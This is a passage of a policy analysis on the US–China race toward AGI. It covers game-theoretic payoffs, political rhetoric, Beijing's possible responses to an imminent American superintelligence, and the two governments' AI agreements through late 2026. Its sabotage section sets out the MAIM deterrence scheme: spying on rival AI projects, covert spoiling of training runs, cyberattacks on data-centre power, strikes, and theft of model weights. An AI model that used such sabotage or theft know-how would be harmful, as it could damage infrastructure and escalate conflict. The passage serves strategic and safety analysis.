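Suppose new evidence raises China's q above 1/3. The evidence could be a breakthrough in an American laboratory, or just the discovery that American leaders were certain AGI would be decisive. China then starts racing too, and the United States gets 2 instead of the 6.8 it expected. If the United States means to race, it therefore has good reason to keep China unconvinced that AGI is decisive. American politicians who announce that the winner will take everything work against this interest.

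### What the example leaves out

Each state in the example is a single player, but companies build most of the leading systems. Kyle Chan said on the podcast with Hass and colleagues that American laboratories are racing one another to AGI, and that this drives their enormous spending on computing power. The laboratories might keep racing even if Washington decided to hold, and Beijing might see little difference between a commercial race and a national one. There are other players too. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

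The example also gives both states the same starting point, whereas the United States has far more computing power. Suppose a shortage of chips cuts China's result from 2 to 1 when both sides race. China would then join a race only if its q exceeded 2/3, rather than 1/3. The best argument that export controls can prevent a race is that they make racing a poor choice for China. But the controls also show Beijing that Washington thinks frontier AI may be decisive, which could raise China's q. Beijing's response so far gives little sign that this has outweighed the deterrent effect.

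The most serious omission is the risk of an accident that harms everyone. Suppose each state that races creates a danger that takes 1 point from both states. Racing alone is then worth 3 + 4q, which beats holding only when q exceeds 3/4. With q at 0.7, the United States would hold as long as China did, and nobody would race. A fairly small shared risk can therefore prevent the race, but only if the government tempted to race believes the risk is real.

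### The American half of the spiral

In 2024, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. (Fear of a German bomb drove the original project, and Allied investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one.)

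*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and declares it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The commission had specifically named AGI, but Trump's order for the plan set a broader goal, to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", which could mean selling the most chips and software.

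Several companies encouraged this way of thinking in March 2025, when they answered the administration's request for ideas for the plan. Abiri reviewed their responses. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that a patchwork of state laws could undermine American leadership. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to deploying AI quickly and warned that a lack of electricity could push developers abroad, though it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess powerful models.

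Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Its supporters said the United States would lose the race to China without it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" rather than burden developers with European-style rules. Democrats were more open to regulation but used similar language. Senator Maria Cantwell told a hearing that "we want to win against China".

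Abiri calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. The companies would have wanted fewer rules even if China had no AI industry, so their warnings are weak evidence about China. The warnings may still be true and sincere, but the fact that officials in both capitals heard them matters more for the security dilemma.

Trump has used the race as a reason not to slow down. On 13 September 2026, he rejected the laboratories' calls for a slower pace because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'*. Nine days later, he told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage "super intelligence" and "not rein it in", in a speech quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026).

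Trump repeated the slogan "Whoever wins SI wins" at a White House press conference on 20 November, after returning from China, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), which credits CBS News. He also said that the two countries could set up safeguards together. He intended to keep restricting advanced chips, but admitted that China would develop its own if it could not buy American ones.

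Taken literally, the slogan implies that q is close to 1. But Trump calls all AI "super intelligence", so he may have been thinking of markets and military strength. At least one Chinese analyst did not take him literally. Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage the risks together while the US keeps its technological advantage.

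### Can a fictional race become real?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), he does find it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he argues that China's words, investment and use of resources do not look like those of a country trying to reach that point first.

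Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how the story of a race could cause one. A state that races may convince its rival that only racing will save it from domination and, wrongly, that mutual restraint is impossible. In the worked example, the first belief raises the rival's q, and the second raises its estimate of the chance that the other side will race. Both beliefs can spread even if the technology does not improve.

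This argument is hard to test. If China began racing in 2028, Ó hÉigeartaigh could say that American rhetoric had caused it, and American hawks could say that they had been right about China. The order of events helps a little, because Beijing responded to the chip controls mainly by pursuing self-reliance rather than AGI. The self-fulfilling race could happen, but it has not so far.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's "almost entirely" is fair for a race to superintelligence but not for AI competition more broadly, because Chinese officials also use competitive language. In 2018, Xi told the Politburo that China must occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies. In the UN speech where he compared AI to a runaway horse, Ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony". Abiri thinks Beijing made a regulatory sacrifice of its own in July 2023, when the final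 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and an accuracy clause that companies could not realistically meet. The evidence for a sacrifice is thin, since regulators kept the political controls and had economic reasons for the changes.

The chip rule of November 2026 shows how each government can present its own moves as responses to the other's. American officials had repeatedly complained that China was not sending rare earths in the expected volume or at the expected pace, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. Washington then published the rule the week Trump visited Shenzhen, and Beijing warned of countermeasures. Their trade truce expires on 10 January. This escalation is over chips and minerals, though, and neither side has responded with a state AGI programme.

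Each side also distrusts the other's proposals for restraint. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, Trump said that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead (Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*). Chinese state media had just accused American executives of proposing a slowdown to preserve US dominance. Both suspicions have some basis, because a slowdown could let the trailing country catch up or preserve the leader's advantage. A proposal alone is therefore weak evidence of a government's intentions. It would be more convincing if the government gave something up first.

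### Is racing a bad bet?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest, even if that country is likely to win. They start from an ordinary prisoner's dilemma and change its payoffs in three steps, stressing that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Outcome | Starting point | Add shared risks | Doubt a decisive advantage | Add gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
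| Neither races | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 4 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 and 0 |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

At first, racing is better whatever the other side does. In the final version, each side does best to hold if it trusts the other to hold, and to race otherwise. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. The worked example has the same structure in its middle range, between 1/3 and 1/2.

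The first change reflects the dangers of rushing. Developers can test a model for dangerous behaviour, but the test is of little use if competition prevents them from stopping when the model fails. And if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need the most capable systems to study and to help with their research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede some of this, but answer that better engineering cannot by itself stop a winner from misusing AGI or a frightened loser from starting a war. Those problems need laws and agreements, which take time.

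Even so, the first change does not alter anyone's best choice, since 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is still more than 0. The second change matters more. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a country might need a very large lead to dominate its rival, because the rival could steal its models, copy them by training on their answers, or sabotage its data centres. Abiri adds that the measured gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, a figure that dates from 2025. In June 2026, David Edelman said on the podcast with Hass and colleagues that estimates of the American lead ranged from three to 18 months.

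Amadori and colleagues summarize a good reply from believers in a decisive advantage, who expect that once AI can do most AI research, the leader's systems will improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small gap will keep growing. Past gaps between models are a poor guide to this, because people still did most of the research that produced them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond that such rapid progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own systems. This weakens the case for racing, but a frightened government might still prefer that risk to letting its rival go first.

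The third change, from 3 to 5 when neither side races, is the least secure. It assumes that the two countries can cooperate and check each other's compliance, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open how likely that is. But they may not need this step. They lower the racer's score because a lead might not be decisive. A lead that is not decisive should also do less harm to the country that falls behind, yet they leave that country's score at 0. If it rose above 1, holding would never be the worse choice, even without cooperation. If they are right about decisive advantage, their case is therefore stronger than their table suggests.

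They do not say whether a country should race if its rival will race regardless, because they consider such a rival unrealistic. Many American hawks think China is one. The hawks therefore disagree with them less about how dangerous a race would be than about whether American restraint would affect what Beijing does.

Rendall and colleagues' October 2026 paper shares two of its three authors with *Against racing to AGI*, so it is not independent support. It mainly adds a distinction between the danger of losing control of AGI and two dangers that older arms races also carried, being overtaken by a rival and triggering a war. A country that won this race could still lose everything by losing control, but knowing this might not stop officials. The paper quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want states to deter one another by threatening sabotage. These three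 think officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were to fall behind a rival.

Rendall and colleagues also suggest that, even without an agreement, American researchers could share their safety methods with China, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would make accidents less likely and signal peaceful intent. But some of these methods also make AI more useful, so Washington would have to choose which ones to share.

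### A lead as insurance

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in a June 2024 series of essays, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that if the two countries were level, neither could risk pausing, whereas a healthy lead would let the United States slow down at the most dangerous moment and "cash in" part of that lead on safety. He added that once it was clear the United States would win, it could offer China a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference if China accepted safety rules and limits on the technology's spread.

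Aschenbrenner also anticipated the objection that China is not racing, writing that the picture could look very different "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilizes. Analysts who say that Beijing is not racing are describing a decision that its leaders could reverse. Their policy on open models changed over a few months in 2026. If the United States slowed down because China seemed relaxed, it could lose much of its lead before it noticed that China had begun to race.

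This danger is more serious if the United States would get little warning. It would probably have time to react if China tried to build the largest models, because Beijing could hardly hide the attempt, but it might have none if China found a method that needed little computing power.

The insurance argument justifies keeping a lead, guarding models against theft and being ready to speed up. It doesn't justify dropping safety rules, since the lead is supposed to leave room for safety. Preparing in this way is different from racing, in the sense of putting speed ahead of safety. But Beijing might not be able to tell the difference, so even careful preparation could worsen the security dilemma.

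Rendall and colleagues doubt that an American government would ever trade its lead for safety. Trump's remarks of September 2026 support that doubt. He told the UN that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" but rejected a slowdown, and after Xi's visit he gave the lead as a reason not to combine the two countries' work on AI. In November he spoke more encouragingly, of joint safeguards, but did not offer to give up any of the lead for them. Rendall and colleagues add that China might attack before it lost the race permanently, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power inside the United States.

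### The missile gap

Sceptics sometimes compare the AI race to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American politicians, journalists and Air Force officers warned that it would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, far more than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, satellite photographs had led American intelligence agencies to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had caught up.

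In both cases, the alarm came from groups with something to gain. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and AI companies want fewer rules and more electricity. Rendall and colleagues note that technology companies do much of the lobbying about China. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to benefit from competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

But Americans in 1960 thought they were falling behind, whereas Trump says the United States is well ahead and must stay there. In the AI case, China's intentions are most likely to be exaggerated, and they are harder to check than a number of missiles.

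The missile buildup after 1961 fits both sides of today's argument. Perhaps the Soviet Union built so many missiles because the United States had built 1,000, in which case a false alarm helped create a real threat. Or perhaps Soviet leaders always meant to catch up, and the early American lead provided several years of safety. Historians have access to many of the Soviet records and still disagree about how much each explanation accounts for. Analysts of Chinese AI policy have no comparable access to the Politburo's papers.

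## What would Beijing do if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence?

China's leaders have not said publicly what they would do if an American laboratory were about to build superintelligence. Their options range from waiting and copying to attacking American data centres, and most of the writing about these options is American conjecture. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, Beijing starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026, gathers its chips at one giant site and steals an American model in early 2027. By November 2026 there was no public sign that Beijing had started to nationalize AI research.

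The newest long study of the question is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close to it, one has it, or both do. The phases could blur together because nobody may be able to tell when AGI has arrived. The study also considers four interpretations of China's current policy and finds a messy mix of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it is not the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be.

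CNAS identifies five ways AGI could shift power between the two countries: faster growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects that follow from these. None is automatic, because a state with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and would sometimes fail. If Chinese leaders agree, they could treat an American AGI as the start of a long contest over how to use it, in which China's factories would matter a lot.

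China's leaders might instead expect that the Communist Party would fall or that China would stop being a great power. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy puts the chance that one of these would happen at about 70% if the United States alone had superintelligence. His main reason for doubt is that, even with superintelligence, the United States would struggle to disable all of China's nuclear warheads, and dozens might survive to be launched in retaliation.

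### Wait and copy

Beijing's easiest response would be to wait, and China is close enough behind for that to make sense. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were about four months behind the frontier. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models behind, while Americans kept describing China as catching up or even winning.

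A follower learns which methods work without having to repeat the failed experiments. A four-month delay also matters little if a country's factories and hospitals need years to adopt a new model. As long as progress is steady, China can therefore spend less on frontier models and more on chips and robots, and still have nearly the same AI.

Self-improving AI would undermine this logic. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman on the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year", which would be a tenfold speed-up. Suppose China is four months behind when an American laboratory achieves this. Four months later, China reaches the same point and speeds up just as much. It is still four months behind, but in that time the Americans have made 40 months' worth of progress at the old pace. The gap in ability is ten times as large as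 before and stays that large.

China might also not achieve the same speed-up, because automated researchers run on chips and the United States has many more of them. China's lag would look small until the acceleration began, so Chinese leaders could not rely on it as a warning and would have to stop waiting while the evidence still seemed to support waiting.

### Pool chips and researchers

If Beijing lost confidence that it could catch up later, it could gather the country's best chips and researchers in one project. Anthropic, which has a stake in the argument because it wants tighter export controls, says Chinese laboratories have world-class talent but lack computing power. Pooling their chips would let them train one very large model sooner, but it would not give China any more chips. Automated research would need a great many, both to train a model and to run thousands of copies of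 it.

The Chinese state could probably force companies to pool their chips and researchers. It owns the telecoms operators and many data centres, and its travel curbs already keep some top researchers in the country. The practical obstacles would be harder to overcome. Engineers have to rework software written for Nvidia's chips before it runs well on Huawei's. Some of the best chips that Chinese companies use are in rented data centres abroad, where Beijing cannot requisition them. A single large site also needs buildings, power and network equipment, which take many months to install even in a hurry. Pooling therefore makes more sense if Beijing sees the danger a year or more ahead. With only a few months' warning, pooling could disrupt the laboratories closest to catching up.

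### Close China's models, and take American ones

Closing Chinese models would be quicker, because officials have already drafted the export controls they would need. Public consultation on the draft was due to end on 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Closing the models would do little to slow an American laboratory that was already ahead. It would make more sense as a way to hide China's progress, or to withhold a new method that might help the Americans reach superintelligence. Beijing does claim that Americans learn from Chinese models. In the headline of *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), China Daily accuses Washington of blaming China while distilling Chinese models.

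China would lose influence abroad. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March, is built on DeepSeek's V3, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen (Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*). Foreign developers could keep the versions they had downloaded but would have to look elsewhere for newer models.

Some Chinese companies have already become more guarded with their models for other reasons. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release. A month earlier, the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries. Webster (2026) judged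 in August, in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness and control. If Chinese companies withheld the weights of more models, that would therefore be weak evidence that Beijing was worried about American superintelligence.

China could also try to steal the weights of the leading American model. This would still be possible if the laboratory kept the model to itself, whereas distillation would not. A model with 2 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories "remarkably lax" and think well-resourced states could obtain their secrets.

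One successful theft of model weights could wipe out a lag of several months. Delaney thinks that if China could keep stealing weights even after AI began to improve itself, the United States might never gain a decisive lead. China would still need enough chips to run the stolen models, and each model would soon be out of date. But theft carries much less risk of war than an attack, so Beijing would probably try it early. American analysts also regard theft as a reasonable response, since CNAS advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

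### Put pressure on chip supply

Factories in Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims, make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that supply chains for top AI hardware are so easily disrupted that a powerful state could cut off the supply for months or even years. Beijing's options would range from restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals again to blockading or invading Taiwan.

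A blockade of Taiwan would stop shipments of new chips but leave existing data centres running. If an American laboratory were six months from superintelligence, it would probably already have most of the chips it needed, so a blockade would be a poor emergency measure. It could slow a race that Beijing expected to last for years, but it would also cut off the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies use and could start a war with the United States. Export controls on minerals are safer but also slow to affect production, because manufacturers hold stocks. Their political effect can be faster, as the truce of October 2025 showed.

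Beijing has wanted Taiwan since long before anyone worried about AGI, and would probably treat AI as at most an additional reason to act. Delaney suggests that Chinese attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

### Sabotage

The argument that China would attack an American AI project comes mainly from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance, or risk losing control of a system that endangered everyone. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. It has three main steps:

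1. **Observe.** Each state spies on the other's AI projects. It looks above all for "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers.
2. **Threaten.** Each state makes clear that it would disable a project that was about to give the other dominance. To keep the threat credible, neither protects its data centres so heavily that the other could no longer disable them. Both build them away from cities, so that an attack would kill few people.
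3. **Escalate.** If the rival carries on, the state starts with covert sabotage, such as quietly spoiling a training run. It can then move to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, to physical strikes on data centres and, as a last resort, to wider hostilities.

Nuclear deterrence works through the threat of retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has done it any harm.

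China probably has the means to take the less severe of these steps. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese state-backed hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications networks so that they could disrupt those services in a crisis. Beijing denies this. Secretly sabotaging a training run would take different skills from cutting off a data centre's power, and there is no public evidence that China has tried to sabotage one.

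Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would fear losing everything, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through such attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, and he admits that they are not fully independent, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected fierce retaliation.

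In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Philip Root of the RAND Corporation models the contest between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. If the two countries play only once, each does best to sabotage the other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. In real life, rivals usually have to deal with each other again, which gives them a reason to hold back. That reason disappears if a government thinks superintelligence will settle the contest for good.

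### Would the threat work?

China would have to know what American laboratories were doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons this would be difficult. First, chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms are not. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials. Second, a breakthrough could come faster than spies could report it. Third, the work is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories, some with several sites. Fourth, spying on a project to see how dangerous it is looks much like stealing its secrets, so it can escalate the conflict. A state could mistakenly attack a harmless cloud-computing project or miss a dangerous one. Arnold thinks China has an easier task than the United States, because American society is more open and American laboratories are poorly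 guarded.

The second objection is that there are no clear red lines. Delaney points out that American companies could expand their computing power and training runs little by little, leaving China no obvious moment to act. Recursion would be an awkward red line for Beijing because Chinese companies are working towards it too. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

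In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, worries more about escalation. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and he thinks a state that reached superintelligence first could block the attack. Meanwhile, both sides would be threatening war over signs that were easy to misread. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI. He also proposes that the United States disperse and harden its data centres in case the promise fails, whereas under MAIM both sides would leave theirs exposed.

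Hendrycks and Khoja replied to the critics in September 2025, although Mazarr's essay came later. Their general answer is that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. They also answer the particular objections:

- On observability, they say most projections give recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which is long enough for a rival to notice. Inspections could later replace some of the spying.
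- On red lines, they say that deterrence can work without precise ones. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly what would count, and no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid.
- On escalation, they say that small early attacks would warn a rival and leave time to negotiate. If the rival ignored them and hardened its sites, its intentions would be clear.

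The general answer is convincing, because a frightened government would consider sabotage whether or not anyone had named it. The comparison with the power grid is weaker, because everyone would notice a blackout, whereas a laboratory automates its research gradually and for ordinary commercial reasons. Hardening is also a poor guide to intentions, since a company protecting its models from theft could look as though it were preparing a bid for dominance. The reply on observability depends on recursion being slow. If it took weeks, China might learn of it too late to respond with anything less than a major attack.

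### Does anyone in China talk about this?

No Chinese official or strategist appears to have discussed MAIM in public. This silence is weak evidence of what they think, because some Chinese strategic writing is classified or hard to find from abroad, and a government planning sabotage would not announce it.

Chinese scholars follow American debates about AGI strategy. In March 2026, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published a Chinese translation of a RAND report on the subject. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Yuan (2026) introduces the report by stressing that both countries want to avoid losing their capacity for self-determination. MAIM starts from the same fear, but Yuan presents that fear as a basis for cooperation and does not mention sabotage. The military authors Rong and Hu, who warned of an "AGI surprise strike", were also concerned with protecting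 China from attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. Mazarr gives a simpler explanation for the silence. He says most reports on official Chinese views agree that Chinese experts do not think a moment of profound strategic disadvantage is approaching. If so, they have had little reason to devise a threat to prevent it.

Americans openly discuss attacking Chinese projects. In a CNAS study, Jacob Stokes advises Washington to run a scenario exercise on the circumstances in which it might intervene to keep China from building AGI. He includes military strikes on Chinese data centres among the options to consider. Chinese planners can read this too, and it gives them a reason to hide and protect their data centres, which would make MAIM harder to establish.

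### Seek a deal

Beijing could instead offer to limit its own AI if the United States slowed down. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to sabotage American laboratories, it would probably accept such limits. Washington would also have more reason to agree if China were not racing ahead while holding the Americans back.

A deal would be most attractive to Beijing while China was behind but still had something to give up. Its bargaining position would weaken as the American lead grew, so it would have to make the offer early, when it was least certain that the danger was real. Negotiations could start from the AI dialogue and incident-reporting channel that the two governments agreed on in September (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

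Beijing could copy, steal and negotiate at the same time, and would probably do all three before risking open sabotage. A physical attack on the United States would make sense only if Chinese leaders were convinced that superintelligence was very close and that they could not survive American control of it.

### Signs of a changed estimate

Beijing could change its mind privately, but most of the stronger responses would be visible. Forced pooling of chips or unlimited purchases from Nvidia would suggest both alarm and a race, although Beijing might only be trying to use scarce chips better or make up for a shortfall at Huawei. The signs in the table point more specifically to fear of an American breakthrough.

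| Sign | Why it would suggest alarm | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| New AI data centres go underground or get military protection | Beijing would be expecting sabotage or strikes | Cheaper cooling, or preparation for an ordinary war (Tencent built a data centre inside a hill in Guizhou years ago) |
| Leaders call self-improving American AI a threat to China's survival and say how they would respond | A deterrent threat works only if the other side hears it | They want a stronger position before negotiations |
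| Beijing offers to let foreigners inspect its laboratories | It would be giving up secrecy to slow the Americans down | It wants looser export controls |

Military activity around Taiwan is a poor sign, because the PLA exercises there for many other reasons.

Official language is easier to change than policy, and it has begun to change. In mid-November 2026, an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and the article does not call for a slowdown. It may express only the journal's own view. But if the leadership decided to give up growth or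 exports because of superintelligence, it would probably first prepare its officials with articles like this one.

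## What has Beijing agreed to, and what limits might it accept?

Beijing has repeatedly told other governments that people must stay in control of AI, but it has not promised any of them that it will limit what Chinese laboratories may build. Its agreements with Washington on AI are political understandings with no legal force, and most only commit the two governments to keep talking.

### Commitments before 2026

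China made its first international commitment on frontier AI at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. It joined the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union in the Bletchley Declaration, which recognizes a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The signatories listed "unintended issues of control" among the possible causes. But they promised only to study the risks together and to develop their "respective" policies, so each government could decide how strict to be. The declaration covers highly capable general-purpose models and does not mention AGI. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies on government testing of new models.

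Two weeks before Bletchley, Xi launched China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, Beijing asked developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", a phrase Chinese officials have repeated since. The initiative also opposed barriers in the AI supply chain, by which Beijing meant American export controls.

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* finds no concrete outcome and compares the meeting to setting up a table for talks. More than two years passed without another round, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

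Xi made a more specific commitment in Lima on 16 November 2024, when he and President Biden "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the sentence. It covers only the decision to use the weapons, so either military could still use AI to detect incoming missiles or suggest targets. It includes no way to verify compliance. Beijing probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since China's leaders had no known wish to let a machine make that decision. Two months earlier, at a conference in Seoul, China had declined to endorse a broader set of principles on military AI. Those principles were not binding either, and about 60 countries, including the United States, had accepted them.

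In July 2025, the Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its 13 points range from data and energy use to help for developing countries. On safety, the plan calls for risk assessment, testing, information-sharing and emergency response, but it does not limit what developers may build. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the same conference. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had promised in its own action plan to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

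WAICO launched a year later with 29 founding signatories. At the Shanghai conference on 17 July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The organization may help Beijing shape technical standards and find users for Chinese models. It could not restrain a race to AGI, because the United States, which has the strongest laboratories, is not a member.

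### Three summits in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May 2026. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry said he and Xi had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

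The two sides disagreed about the purpose of the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who became the main American negotiator, said there would probably be no such talks if China were ahead. He wanted to start from "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Asia Times reports that Chinese commentators said Washington wanted a summit on AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

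Contacts resumed before Xi's visit to Washington in September. The two countries' science chiefs met at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, where both countries signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans kept chip export controls, which Beijing has long wanted to reopen, out of the talks. Xinhua's summary of the meeting did not mention the American proposal.

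Beijing accepted the proposal within the week. The White House published its account on 25 September, and the State Council published China's the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The table compares the two accounts and what each side later said about the agenda and the Shenzhen summit of 19 November.

| Subject | Washington's version | Beijing's version |
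|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Topics | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency contact | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Testing models before release | Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices | Absent from the public summary |
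| AI in military decisions | Bessent said humans should always take part | Xi said only that AI must stay under human control |

Apart from their name for AI, the September texts are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Beijing's September text and its account of the November summit both used "AI" throughout. Chinese negotiators may have accepted the American name for use in American documents, or the White House may have overstated what they had accepted.

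The name could mislead foreign readers. Trump's term covers all AI, so the two governments have not set up a forum on superintelligence in the usual sense. The literal Chinese translation (超级智能) is already the ordinary word for superintelligence. If Beijing had adopted it, Chinese officials would have appeared to be announcing talks about machines far more intelligent than people. Negotiators who later wanted to limit superintelligence would also need another word for it.

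### The Shenzhen understanding

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides at the Shenzhen meeting to exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", but wanted "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

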